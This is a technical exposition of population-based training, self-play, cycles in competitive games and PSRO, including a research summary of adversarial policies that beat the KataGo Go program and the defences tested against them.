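Jaderberg and colleagues use a toy problem to show why population-based training helps. Two learners start at the point (0.9, 0.9), and the best possible score, 1.2, is at (0, 0). One learner can reduce only the first number and the other only the second, so alone, each scores about 0.4. If the weaker learner copies the better one every four steps and then slightly changes its direction, the two reach the best score. Most of the improvement came from the copying and only a little from the changes of direction.

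In a larger test, 40 networks learned to play 15 levels of a three-dimensional video game environment. The best network averaged 106% of human performance with PBT and 93% without it. Copying only the weights or only the hyperparameters helped less than copying both. The method is greedy, so it always favours whatever scores best now. Results were worse and less consistent with ten networks or fewer.

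Apart from luck, a network's score in these experiments did not depend on what the other networks did. This is the condition under which copying a peer is safe, as in Ueda's slot machine example. Much current use of PBT is of this kind. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's software for training robots in simulation, includes a version in which each worker trains independently and the best workers' weights replace those of the worst. Researchers are still developing variants, such as *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025). *LLMZero* (2026), a system in which a language model chooses the training settings for other language models, describes combining it with PBT as a natural next step.

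### When the score comes from matches

When the networks play against each other, each network's score depends on the others. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents this way on Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flag, in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019).

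The agents played thousands of matches in parallel, with teammates and opponents drawn from the population and usually of similar skill. Each agent had an Elo rating based on these matches. From time to time, the program compared two agents, using their ratings to estimate how often a team of two copies of one would beat a team of two copies of the other. If the stronger agent's estimated chance of winning reached 70%, a gap of about 74 rating points, the weaker agent copied its weights, hyperparameters and internal rewards. Internal rewards are the points an agent gives itself for events such as picking up a flag. Each copied value had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. After a change, the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

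The two agents never had to play that match. Ratings put all agents in a single order, so they can't represent a cycle. An agent could in principle copy another that it would beat.

Teams of two trained agents captured 16 more flags per game, on average, than teams of two human players. Jaderberg and his co-authors also asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On one complex map that the agents had not trained on, the testers could win consistently after six hours of practice. They mapped the routes the agents preferred and coordinated their attacks to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, as in training, the testers won only 25% of games after twelve hours of practice. A high rating within the population therefore didn't protect the agents from outsiders who studied them. This doesn't show that the game has a cycle, because a fixed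 agent can have a weakness in any game.

### Plain self-play

Plain self-play has one learner, which trains against a copy of its latest version until it wins. The improved agent then becomes the new opponent, and the process repeats. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this vanilla self-play, and others call it naive self-play.

Agents learn more easily against opponents of equal strength. Under the Elo formula, an agent that improves by 100 points raises its win rate from 50% to 64% against an equal opponent, but only from 99.0% to 99.4% against one 800 points weaker. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that training against a much weaker opponent therefore gives almost no signal about which changes help.

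The method is still common. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses it to train language models on two-player zero-sum text games. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that agents for this card game did slightly better when trained against their current version than against saved earlier versions, with win rates 1 to 3 percentage points higher for one of the learning methods. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) mixes the two approaches by drawing each opponent from a pool of past versions and giving the latest one extra weight.

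Each version of a self-play agent beats the one before it, as do the successive actions of an imitator that keeps losing, so the reasoning in the proof of the money-pump theorem applies here too. If there are finitely many strategies and the learner always finds a winning reply when one exists, self-play can go on forever only in a game with a cycle. Without a cycle, it ends at a strategy that nothing beats.

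But the two chains can take different routes, because an opponent chooses where to lead an imitator, while a self-play learner chooses its own next step. Suppose that each learner finds the exact best response in the earlier game, where an action B beats rock, paper and scissors. If a win with B is worth 2 and other wins are worth 1, the best response to rock is B, and self-play stops there after one step, although an imitator that starts on rock is still a money pump. If a win with B is worth only 0.5, the best response to rock is paper, and self-play goes round the cycle without ever trying B. A cycle somewhere in the game therefore makes an imitator exploitable, but does not necessarily make self-play fail.

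### Four differences from the imitator

| | Imitate-if-better | PBT with matches | Plain self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the learner copies | its opponent | a peer in the population | its own latest version |
| What it compares | payoffs in one round | ratings or averages over many opponents | results against its latest version |
| What it copies | one action | a whole policy and its training settings | a whole policy, which it then trains further |
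| Who can exploit it | its opponent, while it is copying | an outsider, after training | a later version, or an outsider |

A policy is an agent's complete way of playing, so copying a network in PBT transfers everything it has learned, including its weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, an imitator that copies "paper" gets only the move, not the opponent's way of choosing it.

The second row matters most for cycles. The imitator in the theorem of Duersch and colleagues copies an action only if it has just beaten the imitator's own. PBT compares averages, so an agent may copy the one with the best average even though it beats that agent. This can also happen in a game without cycles, as in the earlier example of three players, where the second-best player got the highest Elo rating.

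### A population of rock, paper and scissors players

Suppose that in a population of ten agents, five always play rock, three always play paper and two always play scissors. Each agent's score is its average result against the whole population, where a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0.

- Rock beats the 20% who play scissors and loses to the 30% who play paper, so it scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.
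- Paper scores 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3.
- Scissors scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

If PBT's copying rule runs without further learning, the two agents in the bottom 20% copy agents from the top 20% in each round.

| After round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | none left |
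| 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.3 | none left |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 | −0.9 | +0.1 | none left |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 | none left | 0 | none left |

The first round removes scissors, the only strategy that beats paper. After four rounds every agent plays paper, and an outsider who plays scissors wins every game. At the start, an outsider could gain at most 0.3 per game on average against random members of the population, by playing paper. Copying the best agents raised that maximum to 1.

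The final population depends on the copying rule. If only the worst agent copies the best one in each round, the first step again turns a scissors player into a paper player, but rock is then the worst strategy. Rock players switch to paper one at a time until the last scissors player has the highest score. The population ends up all scissors, so the outsider should now play rock.

Stopping before the first round and keeping only the best agent would still leave a problem. That agent plays paper and loses every game to the two scissors players, which have the lowest score in the population.

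With mutation, the process doesn't stop. If one agent in an all-paper population switches to scissors, it beats the other nine and scores 0.9. The others copy it, and scissors takes over. A later rock mutant replaces scissors in the same way, then a paper mutant replaces rock, and the population is all paper again. A mutant that appears too early, such as a rock player among paper players, loses and soon disappears.

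Real PBT gets new strategies mostly from learning. It perturbs the agents' hyperparameters, and in Capture the Flag also their internal rewards, and the agents then keep training against the population. If nearly everyone plays paper, that training also rewards switching to scissors, so learning can drive the same cycle as mutation.

The population as a whole loses nothing, because each win for one agent is a loss for another. The ten scores at the start add up to 5 × (−0.1) + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × (−0.2) = 0, and they still add up to zero after every round. A money pump needs someone outside the group of copiers to collect the gains. The harm from a cycle in a zero-sum population is wasted computation and a final agent that an outsider can beat.

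### Copying in proportion to the gap

PBT's 20% rule depends only on rank, so an agent that is slightly worse than the rest gives up its whole policy. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (1994), the economist Karl Schlag studied a gentler rule called proportional imitation. He considered players who meet at random and then see how one other player did. A player using this rule never copies someone who did worse, and copies someone who did better with a probability proportional to how much better they did. Schlag found that it outperforms all other rules that increase a player's expected payoff whatever the payoffs of the game.

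In a large population, the rule leads to a simple equation. Let x_i be the share of players who use strategy i, and let f_i be that strategy's average payoff.

1. A player who uses i observes a player who uses j with probability x_j. The same is true the other way round, so the two kinds of meeting are equally common.
2. If the j player did better by some amount, the i player may switch to j, and if the i player did better, the j player may switch to i. Since the chance of switching is proportional to the gap, the flow from i to j minus the flow from j to i is proportional to x_i × x_j × (f_j − f_i).
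3. Adding up these flows over all strategies gives the rate at which the share of i changes:

dx_i/dt = x_i × (f_i − f̄)

where f̄ is the average payoff in the population, and the unit of time absorbs the constant of proportionality. This is the replicator equation, which biologists also use to describe natural selection. A strategy's share grows if it does better than average and shrinks if it does worse. Schlag proved that the equation approximates a large population in the short run.

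Step 2 requires the chance of copying to be exactly proportional to the gap. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) shows that the replicator equation no longer describes the population if the chance depends nonlinearly on the gap. This is the case under the popular Fermi rule, which adds noise to the decision to copy.

In rock-paper-scissors the average payoff is always zero, so with shares r, p and s the equation becomes:

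- dr/dt = r(s − p)
- dp/dt = p(r − s)
- ds/dt = s(p − r)

In the population with 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, these rates are −0.05, +0.09 and −0.04. Paper grows, as it does under PBT, but scissors shrinks gradually instead of vanishing. As paper spreads and rock declines, scissors starts to do better than average and recovers.

The product r × p × s never changes, because its growth rate is (s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r) = 0. It starts at 0.03, and at the even mixture it would be about 0.037, so the shares never reach that mixture. They circle it, with each strategy's share moving between about 18% and 52%. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) proves that a related copying rule produces the same closed orbits. Over a full orbit, each share averages exactly a third.

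The orbits are exact only in an infinitely large population. *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift* (2010) describes how they drift randomly in a finite one. A strategy whose share drifts to zero can't return by copying alone.

Self-play that improves in small steps can behave similarly. Savcı (2026) explains in *GARIP* that if both players keep adjusting their mixtures towards higher payoffs, they orbit the Nash equilibrium without reaching it, although their average mixtures over time converge to it. Averaging doesn't help much in practice, since developers usually keep the last network.

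### Cycling in repeated rock-paper-scissors

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, measured this in a game of ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, won by whoever took more rounds. The agents could remember the last three rounds. The researchers trained a neural network by plain self-play for 12,800 games, saved 100 versions along the way, and played every version against every other 30 times.

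Versions usually beat their immediate predecessors, but they alternated between winning and losing against versions from further back or further ahead. If training had made steady progress, each version would have beaten all earlier ones and lost to all later ones. A network trained against its whole history came much closer to that pattern.

A win rate from 30 games is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, so a single result is weak evidence. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which makes similar tables for simulated badminton, uses 200 rallies per pair, which reduces the uncertainty to about 7 points. The evidence for cycling in the rock-paper-scissors experiment is the pattern across the whole table, which comes from a single training run that Hernandez and colleagues describe as representative of many.

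Hernandez and his co-authors also compared whole sets of versions, treating each set as one player who could mix its versions in the best possible way. By this measure, plain self-play did about as well as the other methods and, surprisingly, better than training against the whole history. They suggest that plain self-play quickly produced versions resembling rock, paper and scissors, and that mixtures of these three can imitate almost any strategy in the game. So the cycling had produced useful agents, but a developer who kept only the last version would have had one that many earlier versions could beat.

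## How much rock-paper-scissors structure real games contain

Most games lie between rock-paper-scissors, which is purely cyclic, and additive games, in which ratings explain every result. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a rating part and a cyclic part, so we can ask how large each part is in a particular game.

### Splitting a game in two

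To find the rating part, give each agent x a rating f(x) equal to its average result against the whole population. The cyclic part is whatever the ratings don't explain:

c(x, y) = Δ(x, y) − [f(x) − f(y)]

In the cyclic part every agent's average result is zero, so its wins against some agents balance its losses against others.

In the three-action game where tit-for-tat lost 8 every three rounds, for example, A beats B by 1, C beats A by 1, and C beats B by 10. If we count each action's tie with itself, A averages 0, B averages −3.67 and C averages 3.67.

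| Pair | Result | Rating gap | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 |
| C against A | 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 |
| C against B | 10 | 7.33 | 2.67 |

The cyclic part is itself a rock-paper-scissors game in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by 2.67. These margins add up to 8, which is what tit-for-tat lost per loop. Rating gaps cancel around any closed loop, so when a tit-for-tat player follows an opponent around a loop, its losses come only from the cyclic part.

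An imitator is still safe in this game because A beats B and C beats A. In both pairs the cyclic part favors the loser, but the rating gap is larger. A game has a cycle only if the cyclic part outweighs the rating gap in at least one pair along a loop.

The split also depends on which players are in the population. With equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, all ratings are zero. In the earlier population of five rock, three paper and two scissors players, paper's rating is +0.3 and scissors' is −0.2, so part of a pure cycle appears as a difference in strength. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes a similar problem with Elo ratings, whose prediction errors can grow quickly when near-copies of an agent join the population.

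### The disc game

Balduzzi and his co-authors use the disc game as their example of a purely cyclic game. Each agent is a point on a round disc, with coordinates measured from the centre, and the result is

Δ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats everyone less than half a turn ahead of it anticlockwise and loses to everyone less than half a turn behind. Agents near the edge win and lose by the most, and an agent at the centre ties with everyone. Rock, scissors and paper are three points a third of a turn apart.

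Self-play makes no progress here. The best response to any agent is the point on the edge a quarter-turn clockwise from it. A learner that starts on the edge and always moves to the best response is back where it started after four steps.

Bertrand and colleagues proved that if a group of agents in the disc game surrounds the centre, a single cycle runs through all of them, and if they all lie to one side of it, there is no cycle. They also proved that any table of win probabilities, once converted to log odds, is a sum of disc games, at most one of which is transitive. They call the whole game transitive if the largest of these disc games is transitive.

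### Policies can form almost any pattern

In a game with many moves, a strategy is a complete plan for every situation, and there are far more plans than moves. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proved that such plans can form almost any pattern of wins and losses:

1. Write down any table that states which of N policies should beat which.
2. Let each policy use its early moves as a code for its own number, and read the opponent's number from the opponent's moves.
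3. Both policies then look up the result in the table and cooperate to produce it. The one that should lose plays badly or resigns.

This works as long as the players can exchange their numbers while a win and a loss are both still possible. If each player can send n bits in that time, the game contains every table with 2^n policies. Czarnecki and colleagues calculated that each player can send 5.58 bits in tic-tac-toe. Since 2^5.58 is about 47.8, every possible table with 47 policies has a matching set of tic-tac-toe policies.

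"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" shows that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 policies, a number with more than 300 digits. The proof gives each player one half of the board, which has 180 points. A player can fill its half in any order, so the order of its moves can encode any of 180! messages, or more than 1,000 bits. When both halves are full, Black resigns if a table of outcomes assigns it a loss for that pair of messages, and otherwise plays the centre point and wins. The same method gives at least 36,000 bits for ten minutes of a modern computer game such as StarCraft.

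The money-pump theorem implies that a player who copies whole policies can lose without limit even in tic-tac-toe, unless it starts with a safe policy, such as perfect play.

The argument doesn't guarantee a cycle in single-move games, because the players have no time to exchange messages. Whether such a game has a cycle depends on its payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors has one, but most of the market games in earlier sections don't, because their payoffs follow an ordering of the actions. Repetition can create a cycle. If the Cournot duopoly lasts 40 rounds and each firm chooses a complete plan for all of them, the plans form a cycle even though the quantities don't. The firms can use small differences in early quantities as a code, and one firm can then give way to the other.

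The policies in this proof are strange because they deliberately lose games according to a list, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to play this way. Their theorem shows that cycles exist within the set of all possible policies, but not that people or learning programs encounter them.

### The spinning top

Czarnecki and colleagues then argue that games people enjoy have two features: practice helps, so stronger players usually beat weaker ones, and players of similar strength have different styles that counter one another. Fewer styles are viable at the highest level, and at the lowest level, few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything. If we stack all strategies by strength and make the width of each level show the size of its cycles, the picture should look like a spinning top, narrow at both ends and widest in the lower middle.

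The paper measures the width with a method called Nash clustering. The method finds the Nash mixture of all the strategies, puts every strategy in that mixture into the first cluster, and repeats the process with the remaining strategies. In the earlier game where B beats rock, paper and scissors, B forms the first cluster alone, and the other three form the second. No cluster loses on average to a later one if both sides mix their strategies in the best way. The size of each cluster measures how cyclic the game is at that level.

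They applied this to nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. For each board game, they created about 2,000 programs, played every pair against each other twice, and removed duplicates, which left about 1,000. In all nine games, the largest clusters contained programs of middling strength. Games invented for research showed a different pattern. In Blotto, where two players divide troops among several battlefields, clusters kept growing as play improved. The result was similar in Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker.

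The main weakness of the evidence is how the researchers chose these strategies. The board-game programs searched a fixed number of moves ahead and played randomly if that wasn't enough to finish the game. Programs with the same settings differed only in their random numbers, which is a poor substitute for the different styles of human players. Of the 2,000 programs, 900 were designed to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues included them to make sure they found the narrow bottom of the spinning top.

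A spinning top can also appear in a game without any interesting structure. Czarnecki and colleagues show this with a random game that draws each agent's rating from a bell curve and gives one side of each pair an extra random advantage. Most agents have middling ratings, so most close matches and most cycles occur among them. The width of the top may therefore reflect how many agents the researchers sampled at each level as much as the game itself.

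The StarCraft II data have a different problem, because the 900 agents came from the training of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, in which new agents learned to beat earlier ones. The earliest agents therefore lost to nearly all the others, as if they were trying to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the data describe AlphaStar's agents and not necessarily StarCraft II.

Cluster size is also an imperfect measure of cycles. Perfect tic-tac-toe players always tie each other, so they can fill a large cluster that contains no cycle. This could make the top of the picture look wider than it is, which would bias the result against the hypothesis.

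Two of their tests avoid sampling. In the first, they built a small artificial game and examined all 161 of its strategies. The largest clusters, with 40 strategies, were in the middle. In the second, they calculated how long a cycle the coding argument guarantees in tic-tac-toe if both players must search at least a certain number of moves ahead. The guaranteed length fell sharply as the search got deeper, though longer cycles could exist.

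### Cycles among human players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play. They collected over a billion records from two chess websites, Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. They treated each narrow range of Elo ratings as one strategy and scored it against another range by the average result between their players. Both the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year they examined. *JiangJun* (2023), which describes a Chinese chess program, reports the same pattern in human games on an online platform, also with players grouped by rating.

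This is weaker evidence for cycles than it might seem from the number of games. A group of players with similar ratings contains many styles, and averaging over them hides any cycle among the individuals. The cycles that remain are among groups, and some may be due to chance. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a group rated 10 points above another should average only about 0.03 per game against it, and it takes roughly 4,000 games to distinguish that from zero. If chance decided which group came out ahead in each pairing, three equal groups would form a cycle a quarter of the time.

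Where two groups never met, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that the Elo formula predicts. The formula can't produce a cycle, so the filled-in results make the game look less cyclic. Sanjaya and colleagues also suggest that cycles may explain why many players get stuck between 1300 and 1700, since a player there needs answers to many different styles. But this range also contains the most players, so we would expect many stuck players there even without cycles.

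Bertrand and colleagues took the opposite view, calling real-world games "transitive, not additive". They used 4.7 million Lichess games in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200, and 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games. They fitted a single disc game to the results and checked whether the players surrounded its centre. When they kept only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, all players lay on one side of the centre, so the fitted game was transitive. StarCraft II was less clearly transitive, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. They concluded that both games are transitive and chess is more so.

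The two sets of findings are compatible, and the two papers share two authors, Czarnecki and Gidel. The chess players in the later study were all strong, and the spinning-top model predicts few cycles among strong players. "Transitive" is also a weaker claim here than in the money-pump theorem, because it describes only the largest component of the game. A smaller cyclic component may remain, and an opponent needs only one cycle to exploit an imitator without limit.

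### Why similar players form a ranking

There is also a mathematical reason to expect few cycles among similar players in any game. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) describes each player by a list of traits, such as the weights of a neural network, and assumes that results change smoothly as the traits change.

The disc game shows how this works, even though it is purely cyclic. Suppose all the agents are close to the point (1, 0). Write one agent as (1 + a₁, a₂) and another as (1 + b₁, b₂), where all four deviations are small. The first agent's result against the second is

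Δ = (b₂ − a₂) + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

The first bracket is a difference of ratings, where an agent's rating is the negative of its second coordinate. The second bracket is the cyclic part, which multiplies two small deviations. If the deviations are about 0.1, the rating gaps are about 0.1 and the cyclic part is about 0.01, so the agents form an almost perfect ranking. If the agents are closer together, with deviations of about 0.01, the cyclic part shrinks to about 0.0001.

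If the agents gather around the centre instead, the rating term disappears, leaving only the cyclic part. The agents still form cycles, however close together they are.

Cebra and Strang proved a general version of this. As a population gathers around one point in the space of traits, the probability that it contains no cycle approaches one, provided that small changes of traits at that point still make a player stronger or weaker. But cycles can survive at an equilibrium in the interior of the space, where no small change helps, if the players differ in more than one trait. An equilibrium at the boundary, where at least one trait has reached its limit, usually produces a ranking.

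This matters for population-based training because its copying tends to make the agents more alike. Their payoff table, which lists the average result between each pair of agents, may then show no cycles even if the game has many.

### Cycles that nobody has seen yet

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems worse than another may be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, paper looks like the better strategy and rock looks useless to someone who has never seen scissors, which beats paper and loses to rock.

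A payoff table can therefore show that a game has a cycle, if the win rates come from enough games, but it can't show that the game has none. Adding an agent to the table can create new cycles but never removes an old one. Unless the rules put the strategies in order, a table without cycles shows only that an imitator is safe when both players use agents from the table.

Go contains a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which human amateurs beat an adversary trained against KataGo, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. Before researchers trained the adversary, Go seemed to have a clear ranking, at least among strong players, and Bertrand and colleagues found that their table of Go programs was mostly transitive. A table without the adversary could not have shown the cycle.

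### How the Go attack works

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* shows that KataGo's predicted chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before it loses the group. More search makes the attack less reliable but doesn't stop it.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
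|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 steps | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million steps | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million steps | 72% | 50 |

With 10 million steps, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the research team learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat anyone. Without further training, the adversary also beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in 6.1% and 3.5% of games, and people have since beaten several other programs with the same method.

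The researchers argue that the result challenges the spinning top hypothesis, under which there should be few cycles at KataGo's level. One reply is that a strategy's height in the spinning top depends on how it does against every possible opponent, not only against people and other programs. A program that loses to such a clumsy opponent may therefore be further from the tip than its other results suggest. This reconciles the hypothesis with the result but makes it less useful, since developers can't tell how close to the tip their program is.

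### Attempts to defend Go programs

The team's first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely. The ring attack has been much harder to defend against, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

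KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. At first 0.08% of its self-play games started from these positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 test games against the new network, even though KataGo used only 32 steps of search. After further training against the updated networks, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps and 17.5% when KataGo used 100,000.

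*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. In one, an arms race, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how new adversaries did against each defence.

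| Defended program | Adversary's win rate | Program's search per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, with added ring positions | 91% (a new trick) | 512 steps |
| KataGo, December 2023, with added ring positions | 65% | 4,096 steps |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more added positions | 56% | 65,536 steps |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 81% | 512 steps |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 42% | 65,536 steps |
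| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 steps |

The new trick in the first row is to get KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then use a rule against repeating earlier positions to stop KataGo from taking a stone back. This adversary needed 6% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, but was much less effective when KataGo searched longer. All the other adversaries in the table used variants of the ring.

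In the arms race, each improved KataGo generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that this included the original one. Each new adversary also generally beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. So the training didn't cycle or lose earlier gains. The problem was that new variants kept appearing, although they differed so little that people found all of them about equally easy to defend against.

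The vision transformer was meant to test Wu's proposed explanation that convolutional networks judge whether a group of stones is safe by a local method that fails for large rings. The attack also worked on the transformer, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect self-play itself, because a program that only plays opponents that choose moves as it does may never have a reason to try the ring. *ResTNet* (2024) combined both types of network and substantially reduced the adversary's average success rate from 70.44%, but such hybrids remain vulnerable to some ring positions.

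Defending against one fixed adversary takes little computing power. In the arms race, finding the new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so the researchers suggest that faster ways of finding attacks might eventually produce a program that resists all of them. Each defence also increased the computing power needed for the next attack. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so these results can't be used to judge how well KataGo's later networks would resist attacks.

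## Training against a mixture of earlier agents

In a game with cycles, an agent that trains only against its latest opponent can forget how to beat earlier ones. The basic remedy is to keep the earlier agents and train each new one against a mixture of them. The main methods differ in how they weight the agents in that mixture.

### Fictitious play as a training method

George Brown introduced fictitious play in 1951. In this method, each player chooses the best response to the mixture of all the opponent's past actions. People can predict the next action of a player who uses this rule, but it works for training because the result is the mixture of all the player's past actions rather than the next action. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that if both players of a finite zero-sum game use the rule, these mixtures approach a Nash equilibrium.

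Suppose both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors and keep their current action when two actions are equally good. They then play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on. They cycle forever, as in plain self-play, but each new run makes up a smaller share of the record than the one before.

| Rounds | Rock, paper, scissors in the record | What a best response wins per round |
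|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 28%, 36%, 36% | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 32.5%, 35.1%, 32.4% | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 34.0%, 32.8%, 33.2% | 0.008 |

Playing a hundred times as many rounds cut the exploitability to about a tenth, so it shrinks like 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play is at least this fast in every zero-sum game. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves this for a large family of rock-paper-scissors games with any number of actions, provided both players make the same choices.

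The general conjecture is false. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved it for the case in which an adversary decides every tie. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with 10 actions in which the exploitability shrinks no faster than 1/t^(1/3), however the players break ties. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) gives, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game in which it shrinks like 1/t^(1/k). The games are built by enlarging rock-paper-scissors step by step, and the construction has been checked in Lean, a proof checker. For k = 5 the game has 31 actions, and cutting the exploitability to a tenth takes about 100,000 times as many rounds.

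### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives every past action the same weight, even one that turned out to be useless. The double oracle method, from McMahan, Gordon and Blum's *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), computes better weights. The paper's running example is a robot that plans a route while an adversary places sensors. There are too many routes to list, but finding the best route past known sensors is easy. The method therefore starts with a few strategies for each player and solves that small game. It then uses an "oracle", any procedure that returns a best response, to find each player's best response among all possible strategies, and adds these responses to the game.

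In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) extended this to neural network strategies. In a symmetric zero-sum game, their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with one agent and works as follows.

1. Fill in the payoff table by playing many matches between every pair of agents.
2. Compute a Nash mixture of the agents in the table.
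3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn at random from that mixture. The opponents stay frozen during this step.
4. If the new agent wins on average, add it to the population and go back to step 1. If no best response wins, stop and output the mixture.

Step 2 can use other mixtures, and some of them turn PSRO into an older method.

| Opponents for the new agent | Method |
|---|---|
| only the latest earlier agent | iterated best response, a form of plain self-play |
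| all earlier agents equally often | fictitious play |
| a Nash mixture of the earlier agents | double oracle |

### Rock-paper-scissors from rock alone

If PSRO begins with an agent that always plays rock, it solves rock-paper-scissors in two steps.

| Population | Nash mixture | Best response | What it wins per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | rock | paper | 1 |
| rock, paper | paper | scissors | 1 |
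| rock, paper, scissors | a third each | none that wins | 0 |

Plain self-play goes through the same three strategies but then returns to rock. PSRO still has paper in its population, so returning to rock doesn't count as progress.

Keeping old agents also helps in the earlier game where plain self-play never tries B because a win with B is worth only 0.5. PSRO still adds paper and scissors first. But against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, each of those three averages zero and B wins 0.5, so PSRO adds B. Nothing beats B, so the new Nash mixture is B alone and training stops.

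### Why it stops at the right place

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives a short proof that PSRO always finishes in a finite game with exact best responses. By definition, no agent in the population can win on average against the population's own Nash mixture, so a best response that does win must be new. With n strategies in the game, PSRO can add at most n − 1 of them.

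When PSRO stops, no strategy in the whole game beats the mixture, so it is a Nash mixture of that game. PSRO may stop long before it has tried every strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, however, Lanctot and colleagues note that it has to try all three actions, because the only Nash mixture uses all of them.

### Why the output is a mixture

In rock-paper-scissors, any single agent from the final population, including the best or the newest, loses every round to a best response if deployed alone. For example, PSRO trained scissors to beat a population whose Nash mixture was paper, but scissors loses to rock, the agent PSRO started with.

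To play a mixture, a program draws one of its agents at random before each match and keeps the draw secret. If it drew "paper" once and kept that agent for a thousand rounds, an opponent could notice and switch to scissors. If the Nash mixture consists of a single agent, as with B, the developer can deploy that agent alone.

Lanctot and his co-authors tested whether the mixture helped in laser tag, a game in which two agents score by hitting each other with a beam. They trained pairs of agents several times, then matched agents from separate training runs and measured how much less reward these new pairs earned than pairs that had trained together. They compared independent training with a parallel version of PSRO that has ten levels of agents.

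| Map | Independent training | PSRO, mixture | PSRO, highest-level agent only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| Small 3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Small 4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

On two maps the loss was about three times as large without the mixture, but on the third the single agent did slightly better. These figures measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar partners, not how much a trained opponent could win against them.

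### Games with too many strategies

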